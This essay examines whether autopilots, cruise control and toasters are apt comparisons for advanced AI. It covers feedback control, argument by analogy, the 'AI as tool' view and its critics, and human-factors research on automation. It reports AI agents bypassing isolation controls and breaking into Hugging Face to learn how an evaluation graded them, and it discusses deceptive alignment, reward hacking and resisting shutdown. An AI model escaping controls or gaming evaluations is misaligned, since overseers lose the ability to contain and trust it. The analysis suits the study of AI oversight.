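# Comparing advanced AI with autopilot and cruise control in arguments about AI risk

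## How cruise control and autopilot work, and what a comparison with AI can show

Arguments about AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause serious or even catastrophic harm, often compare AI with automatic machines that people already use. The usual examples are aircraft autopilot, cruise control in cars, route planners such as Google Maps, and household devices such as toasters. People who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous point out that society trusts these machines, and they expect AI to earn the same trust. Some of their opponents accept the comparison but see it as a warning, because automation has a long record of accidents. Others reject it because they think a device that does one job has too little in common with a system that can take on almost any task in pursuit of a goal with no clear stopping point.

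This disagreement is partly about AI and partly about what an autopilot or a cruise control is. Cruise control is the easiest of these devices to understand completely, which is relevant to the comparison.

### Cruise control as feedback

Chrysler introduced cruise control in 1958 as an option on its Imperial, according to Caltech's *Cruise control*. The device repeatedly measures the car's speed, subtracts it from the speed the driver has set, and opens or closes the throttle according to the difference. Engineers call this feedback because each adjustment affects the next measurement, and so the next adjustment.

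A small calculation shows what feedback achieves and where it falls short. Take a car of 1,000 kg that meets 50 newtons (N) of drag for every metre per second of speed, the figures in a teaching example, the University of Alberta's *Modeling a Cruise Control System*. The driver sets 30 m/s, which is 108 km/h. The simplest controller makes the engine force proportional to the error, meaning the set speed minus the actual speed. If the gain (the constant of proportion) is 450 N per m/s, then at speed v

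engine force = 450 × (30 − v)

drag = 50 × v

and the speed stops changing when the two are equal:

450 × (30 − v) = 50 × v, so v = 450 × 30 / 500 = 27 m/s.

The car settles 3 m/s below the speed the driver set because a proportional controller produces force only when there is an error, meaning a gap between the actual and set speeds. At 30 m/s it would produce none, so drag would slow the car. At 27 m/s, the 3 m/s error produces 1,350 N of force, which equals the drag at that speed.

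If the road then rises so that gravity pulls the car back with 600 N (a gradient of about 6 per cent for this car), the balance becomes 450 × (30 − v) = 50 × v + 600, and the car settles at 12,900 / 500 = 25.8 m/s, a loss of 1.2 m/s. A driver who held the throttle at 1,350 N would have lost 12 m/s on the same hill. Feedback cuts the loss of speed to a tenth without measuring the hill.

A higher gain shrinks the remaining error but doesn't remove it, and it has drawbacks. In the University of Alberta's *Solution to the Cruise Control Problem Using PID control*, a gain of 10,000 brings the error close to zero, but the simulated car goes from rest to 10 m/s in under half a second. The initial force would be 100,000 N, about ten times the car's weight.

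The usual fix is to add an integral term, a second contribution to the engine force that depends on the running total of the error. The total rises while the car is below 30 m/s, opening the throttle further, and falls if the car overshoots. Åström and Murray (2020) give a short proof in *Feedback Systems* that this removes the error. If the car settles at a constant speed and engine force, the running total must also be constant. That is possible only if the error is zero, so the car must have settled at 30 m/s. On the flat, the integral term then supplies the full 1,500 N needed to overcome drag, and on the hill it supplies 2,100 N. Atanasov, in *Feedback Control Principles*, simulated a car with this kind of controller on slopes of up to 10 degrees, then with masses of 200 and 800 kg. The same two gains brought it to the set speed each time.

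The proof assumes that the car can settle, and it can settle at 30 m/s only if the engine can deliver enough force. If this engine could give at most 2,000 N, the car would stay at 28 m/s on the hill, 2 m/s too slow, and the running total of the error would keep growing even though the throttle was already fully open. After the crest, the controller would keep the throttle fully open well past 30 m/s, until the car had gone too fast for long enough to bring the total back down. Engineers call this problem windup and design against it. It is a modest example of a machine working badly outside its operating conditions, the stated circumstances it was designed for.

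Basic cruise control takes in the car's current speed and puts out a throttle setting, and the driver sets the target speed. Newer versions with radar also measure the distance to the car ahead. The basic version has no representation of the road, the traffic or the purpose of the journey. An engineer can work out by hand, in advance, where the speed will settle, how quickly, and what will disturb it.

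### What an autopilot does and what it leaves to the pilot

An aircraft autopilot is largely a collection of such loops. In the altitude-hold mode described in one aircraft manual, *TM 1-1510-218-10*, the pitch command (how far to raise or lower the nose) is proportional to the difference between the selected and measured altitudes, with a gain that varies with airspeed. Servos, which are small motors on the control linkages, move the controls. The autopilot in most small aircraft controls only pitch and roll. It can hold a heading and an altitude by itself or follow a programmed course from the navigation system, according to *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

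Pilots call each of these settings a mode. SmartCockpit's *Automatic Flight Control System*, which covers one family of regional jets, lists modes that hold an altitude, a rate of climb or an airspeed, and modes that capture and then track a heading, a radio beacon or the approach path to a runway. The pilot selects the mode and sets the value, but the system makes some mode changes itself. On these jets, for example, it switches from capture mode to altitude hold when the aircraft reaches the preselected altitude. Modes can also have conditions on their use, such as altitude preselect, which the pilot cannot select without valid data from the air data computer.

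Besides their modes, many recent autopilots have envelope protection, functions that help keep the aircraft within safe speeds and attitudes (*Flight Training*, 2022). In 2006 the FAA revised its autopilot standards for new transport aircraft so that future designs would have speed protection, a way for the pilot to override the autopilot, and better cockpit indications of what the system is doing (AIN, *FAA issues revised autopilot standards*, 2006).

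The rules on disconnecting an autopilot are strict. Under the FAA's *Flight guidance system* (2022), each pilot must have a quick disengagement control on the control wheel, within easy reach when the pilot is flying by hand. The manufacturer must assess what would happen if the autopilot failed to disengage on command, and switching modes must not disturb the flight path more than slightly. Garmin's *Basic Autopilot Operation*, a manufacturer's guide, lists other ways to disconnect, including pulling the circuit breakers, and describes a tone that sounds when the autopilot disconnects. But disconnecting does not always make the aircraft safe. Guidance from the Department of Transportation (2013) calls for an alert to the crew when flying by hand after disengagement could demand exceptional skill, for instance when the aircraft is badly out of trim.

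With all this equipment, the autopilot can stay engaged from shortly after take-off until shortly before landing. The pilot must still select modes and reset the target altitude and, according to the magazine Flying, must monitor the active modes and the trim throughout. The pilot also decides where to fly, whether to divert because of a storm, whether the instrument readings make sense, and whether to use the autopilot at all. If the pilot enters the wrong altitude, the autopilot will accurately fly to that altitude.

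### How an AI agent differs in construction

Developers build an AI agent around a language model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values, first so that the network predicts text well and later so that its outputs score well with human or automatic graders. No engineer writes the rule that turns input into output, which is why the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra rejects the comparison with Google Maps. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop. It gives the model the task and a record of what has happened so far, and the model produces text. If the text contains a command in an agreed format, the program carries it out, for example by running code, opening a web page or sending an email. The program then adds the result to the record and returns the record to the model. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished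 or when it reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

An AI agent also uses feedback, as cruise control does, but its set value is a sentence. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the cost of its web servers. The loop subtracts the actual cost from a desired one only if the model happens to write code that does so. What counts as progress depends on how the model learned in training to process the request. The agent can take any action available through the software it has permission to operate. Deleting idle machines, cancelling a contract or switching off the backups would all lower the bill. Three lines of algebra gave the car's final speed, but nobody has comparable algebra for the agent, so its developers run it many times and look at what it does.

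*Narrow automation* is a machine or program that does one kind of task under stated conditions. A *general system* can take on many unrelated tasks, including ones its makers did not foresee. A *tool* does a set task or gives information, and leaves the choice of aims and further actions to its user. An *agent* chooses and carries out actions to bring about a result. A system can be general without being an agent, or an agent without being general. A chess program that plays its own moves is a very narrow agent, while a language model that only answers questions is a general system used as a tool. Cruise control and autopilot are narrow tools, whereas an AI agent is general and built to act as an agent. Anyone who relies on the comparison should therefore make clear which of these two differences they take to be harmless. Despite formal measures of agency, it is still disputed whether tools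 and agents differ in kind or only in degree.

An *open-ended goal*, such as "make as much money as possible", sets no limit on the time, resources or means used to pursue it. Cruise control's goal of holding 30 m/s has no end date either, but the system can act only through the throttle. Many tasks described in ordinary language fall between the two. A request to book a table for two tonight for under £80 has a deadline, a budget and a recognisable end, but it doesn't specify which means are acceptable. Nobody thinks to add that the assistant should not cancel another diner's booking to free a table.

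### When a likeness supports a conclusion

An argument from analogy infers that because two things share some properties they probably share a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives its general form:

1. Two things, S and T, share some known properties.
2. One more property, Q, belongs to S.
3. So T probably has Q too, or something close to it.

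S is the source (here, the autopilot) and T is the target (here, advanced AI). The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it can be strong or almost nonexistent. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to think they were inhabited.

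The number of similarities doesn't show whether such an argument is sound. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour tend to gather in groups, but nobody would infer that congruent line segments do. A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which has led to the suggestion that simple life might exist on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but the ancient planet is the better candidate for life because cold makes life less likely.

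The strength of an analogy depends on how the properties are connected within the source. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse required that a causal relation connect the known similarities with the inferred feature, and that there be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of relation in the target. Paul Bartha later required a clear connection in the source between the shared properties and the further one, and no critical difference that would break that connection in the target. For our purposes, the test is whether the shared properties cause the property in the conclusion. Applied strictly, this test is a little too demanding. When Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that metal points would attract lightning, he had a list of twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity but no known mechanism. The similarity was still close enough to justify the trial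 he asked for.

The safety of autopilots doesn't show that advanced AI will be safe too. Both are automatic, run on computers and do work that people used to do, but the same is true of many dangerous machines. Autopilots are safe because designers can analyse their control loops, they have only a short list of modes, and a trained pilot sets the values and watches the result. The pilot can also disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control wheel, and the autopilot has no output through which it could interfere with that button. An argument from autopilots to AI therefore needs a further premise, that advanced AI will share these features or have others that keep it safe. That may be true, but the evidence has to come from AI systems and the people who supervise them, not from the good safety record of autopilots.

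The opposite argument, that autopilots crash and so AI will too, also depends on whether the causes of those crashes apply to AI. We can learn almost nothing about language models from a crash caused by a blocked airspeed probe. We can learn more from one that happened because a supervisor stopped checking a machine after it had been right five hundred times, since an AI agent could easily build up a similar record and its supervisor could react the same way. Such accidents are evidence that people will overlook some AI errors. They are much weaker evidence for misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended, because a control loop that holds an altitude has little capacity to fail that way.

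Both arguments also depend on a shift in the meaning of "safe". Autopilots are safe in the sense that accidents are rare when a trained crew uses certified equipment within its operating conditions. Calling advanced AI safe usually means that no catastrophe will follow from systems released into the world, where the quality of supervision varies widely. An analogy supports a modest conclusion more easily than an ambitious one, and the conclusion tends to become more ambitious when the meaning shifts.

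### Whether to argue from analogies at all

The autopilot is one of many comparisons people make with AI. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collected 55 of them and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what its side effects are. They include brains, aliens, demons, electricity, slaves and nuclear weapons. Maas puts "tool" among the ways people relate to AI, and the term directs policymakers towards questions of reliability and engineering. "Agent" is among the descriptions of how AI works, and raises questions about incentives, goals and harmful interactions between several agents. The comparison closest to the autopilot is "autonomous system", which raises questions about human control and who is responsible for a failure. Under this scheme "tool" and "agent"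 are compatible, since someone could use a system that works as an agent as a mere tool.

Lawyers have likened autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, to combatants, to child soldiers and to animals in war, and each comparison leads to a different answer about their legality. The effect of a comparison on opinion can be modest, though. Maas cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Law-and-order measures were more popular in both groups, but those who read about a "virus" gave more weight to measures resembling public health.

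Writers have so many comparisons to choose from that they can nearly always find one that suits their argument. Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, made this complaint in 2024, mostly against people who warn of AI risk. Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still maul its keeper as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal was a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He granted that the comparison shows misalignment is possible, but argued that it gives no reason to think misalignment is likely. He suspected that people choose it because the image is memorable. He had the same doubt about comparisons with evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced creatures who want many other things. He asked why AI training should be compared with evolution rather than with what one person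 learns in a lifetime. He agreed that Google Maps is a bad comparison for advanced AI, and asked people to judge the frightening comparisons just as rigorously.

Barnett distinguished three uses of an analogy. It can explain an unfamiliar concept, evoke a picture in someone's mind, or serve as an example from a reference class, a set of comparable cases used to estimate how often something happens. He accepted the first two uses, provided nobody mistakes them for arguments. An example from a reference class is an argument, but a weak one until somebody has searched for all the relevant cases, including those that count against the conclusion. Neither of the autopilot arguments rests on such a search. Anyone who offers the autopilot as evidence about automation in general should also consider lifts, pacemakers, trading programs and factory robots, and give some reason for thinking that advanced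 AI belongs in that class. Barnett advised relying much less on analogies and arguing directly about how AI systems work.

One reply is that this advice is impossible to follow, because people who are told that AI runs on computer chips will draw on what they know of other things that run on chips, which will help them in some respects and mislead them in others. Research on thinking gives this reply some support. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people often reason about electric current through a mental model of flowing water. A critic added that Barnett's own forecast, which he presented as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, leaves its reasoning less visible than an open analogy would. That is a fair criticism of the forecast but a weaker defence of using analogies in argument, because a comparison can be indispensable for understanding a claim without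 being evidence that the claim is true, and Barnett had already allowed comparisons that explain.

A more useful reply is that an analogy may make one limited point, and that critics should judge that point rather than the overall resemblance. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings, and the comparison is useful even though fields and strings differ in most other ways. On this view, asking whether advanced AI is on the whole more like an autopilot or a chimpanzee is a waste of time. This fits the causal test well, because the causes behind a limited point can be traced. The claim that people watch a machine less closely the longer it has worked without trouble is mainly about people, so the great differences between an altitude-hold loop and a language model do little to weaken it. Those differences matter a good deal to the claim that a human can always switch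 the machine off, because that depends on how the machine works and what it can affect.

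## The view that AI is a tool like earlier automation

People who call AI a tool may mean any of three things. Some mean that AI has no intentions and so cannot turn against anyone. Some mean that it automates human skills without gaining the independence of a mind. Others expect AI's owners to keep control of it, however capable it becomes, using methods that other industries already use. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. For example, someone could believe that AI agents pursue goals in every sense that matters and still trust ordinary controls to hold them. It is also possible to expect terrible accidents from AI while being certain that it has no intentions.

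### AI as a machine without intentions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made this case in a Robohub essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), which told people worried about malevolent AI to relax. He thought they had confused real progress in machine learning with the far harder task of building a machine with a will. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, could produce a program that picked out pictures of cats, but the program could not recognize that cats are more like dogs than salamanders. He wrote that deep learning also did not give a machine "intent" or any overarching goals.

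Brooks considered the Roomba perhaps the most purposeful robot of its time. It started cleaning on schedule, found its way around rearranged furniture, and circled a dirty patch until its acoustic sensor picked up little more debris. But it treated a person like any other obstacle and had no notion that houses exist. Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions, a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and hands or other tools to outmanoeuvre them. He thought each of these was harder than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch, which engineers had only just managed after a century of flight. He expected the work to take "most likely, centuries". With spectacular luck, he thought, the next thirty years might produce AI with "the intentionality of a lizard", and robots that used it would be useful tools.

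Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, explained why people overrate machines. If a person can label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, we rightly assume they could also find the baby in the picture and pick it up. The program that produced such labels could do neither, and a collage of baby parts might have fooled it. Brooks compared fearing runaway AI on this evidence to seeing a more efficient petrol engine and concluding that warp drives were close.

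In an essay quoted by Fortune (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that billions of years of evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, and that AI has no such history (AIwire, *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023).

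Much of Brooks's case rested on how distant capable AI was in 2014, and that part is now outdated. He cited the Cyc project, whose staff had spent twenty years writing logical sentences about everyday life, as a sign of how hard it is to give a machine common sense. Language models have since learned much of that knowledge from ordinary text. He also said that nobody was really trying to connect a broad understanding of the world to a robot, and several robotics laboratories have now done it. *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), by a former software developer in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, describes a July 2026 incident in which AI models acted on outside systems without a robot body. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them, exploited vulnerabilities, and reached outside systems, including those of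 Hugging Face, a repository for machine-learning tools. Brooks's lizard forecast runs until 2044, and there is no agreed way to measure a lizard's intentionality in software, but his timescale of "centuries" is no longer a good reason to be unconcerned.

The claim about intentions doesn't depend on dates, but a machine could do harm even if the claim is true. The same columnist, who remains unpersuaded by many of the doom scenarios, observes that the models did not have to become conscious or decide to take over the world. They only had to be capable enough to get past restrictions that their developers expected to hold. Brooks set out to rule out malevolence, which this kind of harm doesn't require.

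Andreessen's step from "not alive" to "no goals" is weaker still. A chess program isn't alive, but an opponent would be wise to assume it will take an undefended queen. In the only sense that matters to its opponent, the program has a goal. Andreessen's remark about evolution is better. AI wasn't bred to fight for its survival, which removes one reason to expect it to do so. But a system might still resist being switched off simply because it could not then finish its task.

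Some writers defended the tool view after the Hugging Face incident. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) called the panic over rogue synthetic minds a broken metaphor, no better than utopian hype, and warned that such language misdirects public concern and law. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly and that they had followed a logical path to an outside server. He blamed observers for accepting the industry's own stories about its products' power. That may well be fair, and it usefully corrects talk of machines rebelling. But if Higgins is right, these agents will take whatever path leads to a result unless somebody closes it, a precaution that a toaster doesn't need because it can't try different paths.

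### What the toaster's record is evidence of

People once toasted bread by holding it near a fire, watching it and adjusting. In *Automated intelligence is not AI*, Katja Grace (2020), who researches the future of AI, explains that a toaster has no alternative approaches to try. It holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for the right length of time, without monitoring or adjusting. Similarly, a person cleaning an oven identifies different kinds of dirt and plans how to remove them, while a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. Carving a rabbit out of chocolate takes knowledge of rabbits, but the shape of a mould already contains all of that knowledge.

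In each case an inflexible mechanism replaced human judgement. Grace gives an economic explanation. Flexible intelligence is useful for almost everything, so people already have some and apply it to each new problem. When one problem keeps recurring, it becomes worth paying once for a device that happens to suit it. Before computers could act much like brains, the replacement for thought had to be something cheap, such as metal.

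The long safe record of household machines is poor evidence about machines that plan. A toaster is safe largely because its designers did the thinking beforehand and left it nothing to decide. Developers of an AI agent leave decisions to the machine because they want it to act intelligently and flexibly during use. The analogy fails because, although both machines save people work, the agent lacks what keeps the toaster safe.

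Grace's reasoning does give the tool view some support. If inflexible devices are the better choice for tasks that recur often, much future automation may still consist of them. For example, a company might have a language model write a simple program once and then run it for years. How much automation takes this form depends on prices, though. People replaced thought with inflexible devices when thought was expensive, and they have less reason to do so as flexible machine intelligence becomes cheaper.

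### Automation of skills without autonomy

In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes three things people might build. *Cognitive automation* puts human skills and concepts into software, through hand-written rules or by fitting a curve to many examples. *Cognitive assistance* uses the same technology to help people understand and decide, as when a designer works with an image generator inside a drawing program. *Cognitive autonomy* would be an artificial mind that set its own goals in an open-ended way and adapted to situations its creators never foresaw. Chollet places nearly all existing AI under automation and calls autonomy science fiction for the foreseeable future.

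In his account, a model fitted to examples works like a database that can also return points between its entries. It can be very useful and convincing, but only if someone has supplied examples close enough to the case at hand. Living things adapt to the unknown, whereas "a cognitive cartoon will perform the scenes you planned for". He argues that improving such a model would not give it this ability to adapt.

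Chollet's main evidence was the driverless car. Investors had put about $100 billion into the field over ten years, roughly half the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo programme, and the resulting cars could handle a controlled subset of driving situations in San Francisco and Phoenix. Getting that far took years of engineering and millions of lines of human-written code. Later developments fit his prediction of gradual, hard-won progress quite well. Waymo's cars now carry passengers in Atlanta too, and Cruise, the other company he named, has left the field.

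Software agents fit this view less well. Nobody at OpenAI planned for its agents to break into another company. A defender of Chollet could reply that the models had seen many descriptions of break-ins during training and combined them, which is still filling in between known points. That may be true, but the safety of an automatic machine depends on whether its makers foresaw what it would do, and a recombination of known techniques can surprise them as much as an original idea. Chollet's strong claim, that AI cannot adapt to situations for which nobody designed it, is hard to maintain after 2026. A weaker claim, that AI becomes less dependable as it moves away from its training examples, remains plausible, but it offers little reassurance to anyone who must rely on such a system in unfamiliar conditions.

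Chollet's definition of autonomy also combines choosing goals with finding unexpected ways to reach them. A system might do the second without the first, using goals that people give it. Most of the worry about AI agents concerns such systems, which fall between Chollet's automation and his autonomy.

### Keeping capable AI under control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They hold this view even though they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term includes technologies with large effects.

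Narayanan and Kapoor begin by shifting the focus from intelligence to power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that intelligence has no single scale and no clear meaning as a comparison between species, and that a loss of control would be a matter of power in any case. Human biology has hardly changed, but human power has grown enormously because people acquired knowledge and tools, and they regard AI as another of those tools. They therefore compare AI with people who are using AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent than those people.

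Tasks that depend on speed are an exception. In chess, a human working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. But Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess. They predicted, for instance, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. When a task demands superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a tightly limited automatic system for the fast part, and people keep control of the whole.

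The danger, on this account, is that AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and that this leads to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, tend to doubt that anyone can keep very capable systems from gaining power. They focus on alignment, the attempt to make a system's aims match those of its developers and users. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather let capability grow and limit the power that comes with it.

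Their methods of control lie between leaving safety decisions to the AI and having a person approve its every action. They think constant approval usually fails, because the approver stops checking carefully or a less careful competitor wins the business. For example, a company might ask an agent to reduce the cost of its web servers. Under the security principle of *least privilege*, the agent's account would let it stop idle machines but not touch the backups. Deletions would be reversible for a month. Software would monitor the agent and alert a person to anything unusual, and a circuit breaker would halt it after, say, five shutdowns in an hour. If the agent malfunctioned, a fail-safe would leave the servers running. Auditors would check its work before the company relied on it and at intervals afterwards. These controls could work even if the agent's aims were slightly wrong and nobody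 understood what went on inside the model.

Good audits need good measurements, and AI developers have focused on how often a system succeeds on average. Narayanan, Kapoor and others later proposed measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy because reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An agent that completes nine tasks in ten may still be hard to depend on if nobody can predict which task it will fail.

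Companies also need a reason to use these controls. The two authors expected the market to provide much of it, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and expected regulation to help where the market falls short. They cited driverless cars, where Waymo had a reputation for caution and prospered, Cruise lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They conceded that social media went differently. A crash is fairly easy to trace to the car, but researchers still disagree about how recommendation algorithms have affected society.

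The argument is weakest where it compares AI with people who use AI, because it assumes that the AI on the human side behaves as a tool. If a supervisor can keep up with an AI agent only by using another, the supervisor's control over the first depends on how far the second can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler and more reliable systems oversee the more capable ones, which would help wherever the simpler system can recognise bad work. The reactor is also a slightly awkward example. Engineers can tightly limit its fast controller because they know which few quantities it must regulate. An agent that rewrites a large program in minutes is both fast and general, and has no obvious narrow part to separate off.

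### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative if we don't know whether its true value is zero and research might tell us. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 per cent. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the figure reflected the astronomers' ignorance, which further measurements removed. By contrast, a 10 per cent estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade mostly reflects how differently the future might unfold, and no observation today is likely to settle the matter.

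Narayanan and Kapoor consider misalignment a speculative risk because the usual stories about it depend on assumptions that may be false. In the best-known story, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system that interpreted its goals so literally would fail at simpler tasks long before anyone gave it important ones. A harder case is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power to stop. They acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but they treat it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI to detect deception, and adding defences outside the model. They also acknowledge that training a system by trial and error to maximise a single score over a long period is notorious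 for producing misalignment. A boat-racing program trained this way learned to circle and hit the same targets for points, and never finished the race. They expect agents built like that to be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world.

Calling a risk "speculative" in this sense indicates how to respond to it but not how small it is. A 2 per cent chance of an asteroid strike was a good reason to keep observing YR4, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend research to reduce the uncertainty about AI, along with general resilience. The comparison is imperfect because astronomers could measure YR4's existing orbit, whereas the AI systems of the 2030s do not exist yet, and how dangerous they are will depend on decisions that companies and governments have still to make. Research could show that present models are safe and still leave much of the later risk as uncertain as that of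 nuclear war.

### The critics and the authors' change of view

The AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, has published a detailed reply to Narayanan and Kapoor titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects six of their theses, including the claims that control is sufficient without alignment and that speculative risks can take a lower priority. The deepest disagreement is over self-improvement. The AI Futures Project expects that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop and become so capable that present estimates of what it cannot do will be irrelevant.

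They also make fun of the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare. By the same reasoning, no machine can be larger than a human, because size has several dimensions and it is unclear whether a very long, thin snake is bigger than a person. Yet a jumbo jet is larger than a human. This is a good answer to anyone who says that superintelligence is meaningless, but a weaker objection to the proposal to talk about power. The group admits that it isn't sure how much the point matters.

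The AI Futures writers think that the least cautious users determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies are even less cautious. They face few regulations and have strong reasons to use their newest models immediately.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that self-improvement would not remove the main limits on AI, because those limits come from what people and institutions allow it to do. They also disputed the claim that doctors were using AI recklessly. A survey by the American Medical Association counted even mild uses such as transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12 per cent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one percentage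 point more than the year before. In a footnote, they acknowledged that their thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if anyone achieved self-improving AI.

Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, objects that they too readily infer AI's continuity with past technologies from the gradual arrival of its effects. In a partial reply, they explain in their guide that they are recommending that society treat AI as it treats other powerful general-purpose technologies, rather than sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They describe this core idea as almost tautological. Their position on safety goes well beyond a tautology, though, since they also write in the guide that achieving control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

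In September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, prompted largely by an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the incident if OpenAI had used them. But they now say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem, and that control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

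They also concede that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model. This is a substantial concession because a year earlier they had summarised their thesis as the claim that risks materialise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, and had therefore told readers to worry less about the speed of development. The incident happened during an evaluation at one of the companies their critics had singled out as the boldest users.

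Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the framework. They still think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They also think the incidents support them on one point, because the agents' misbehaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, which gave society a warning in time. That is somewhat encouraging, but the incidents people discover will tend to be the badly hidden ones. The warning is also useful only if people act on it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it is an open question whether the fierce public reaction will change how AI companies behave. They regard the answer as a test of their framework.

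## The view that ordinary automation is itself a warning

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls in which software monitors an AI agent and alerts a person when the agent does something unusual. That person then has to understand the problem and fix it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied people in this position for decades. Those who apply the findings to AI accept the comparison with an autopilot, and it worries them. No autopilot has had aims of its own, but people have died because a crew misunderstood what the automation was doing or because its designers misjudged the crew.

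### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial process plants. It describes a designer who considers human operators unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which is often the hardest part of the job. They must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

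Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots the target in both directions. An operator who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again. Yet operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs better handling than usual. They also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter of an hour or more before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of staff who had once run them manually, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

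Monitoring is no easier. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer has the job because it makes better decisions than a person, the person has no good standard for checking those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

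A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. The car in the cruise control calculation needs 1,500 N to hold 30 m/s on the flat. If its engine can produce at most 2,000 N and a brake begins to bind, the controller adds force to match the extra drag, and the speedometer stays at 30. A driver working the pedal would feel the car growing sluggish, but with cruise control on, the speed doesn't drop until the brake's drag passes 500 N and the engine is at its limit. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously.

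Her remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift and having them practice on simulators, although simulators can't prepare them for faults that nobody has anticipated. Where people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she thought the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. (The essayist Gwern Branwen expects anyone who accepts that inefficiency to lose out to competitors.) She also suspected that the most successful systems would need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

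*AI and the ironies of automation*, a software practitioner's blog post, applies Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation" to offices where AI agents do the work and a person watches in case anything goes wrong. For example, an agent might be used to cut the cost of a company's web servers. An engineer who once managed the servers by hand may remember that an apparently idle machine runs the payroll once a month. A successor who has only ever approved the agent's changes may not know this, and so may have no reason to object when the agent proposes to delete the machine.

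### Air France 447

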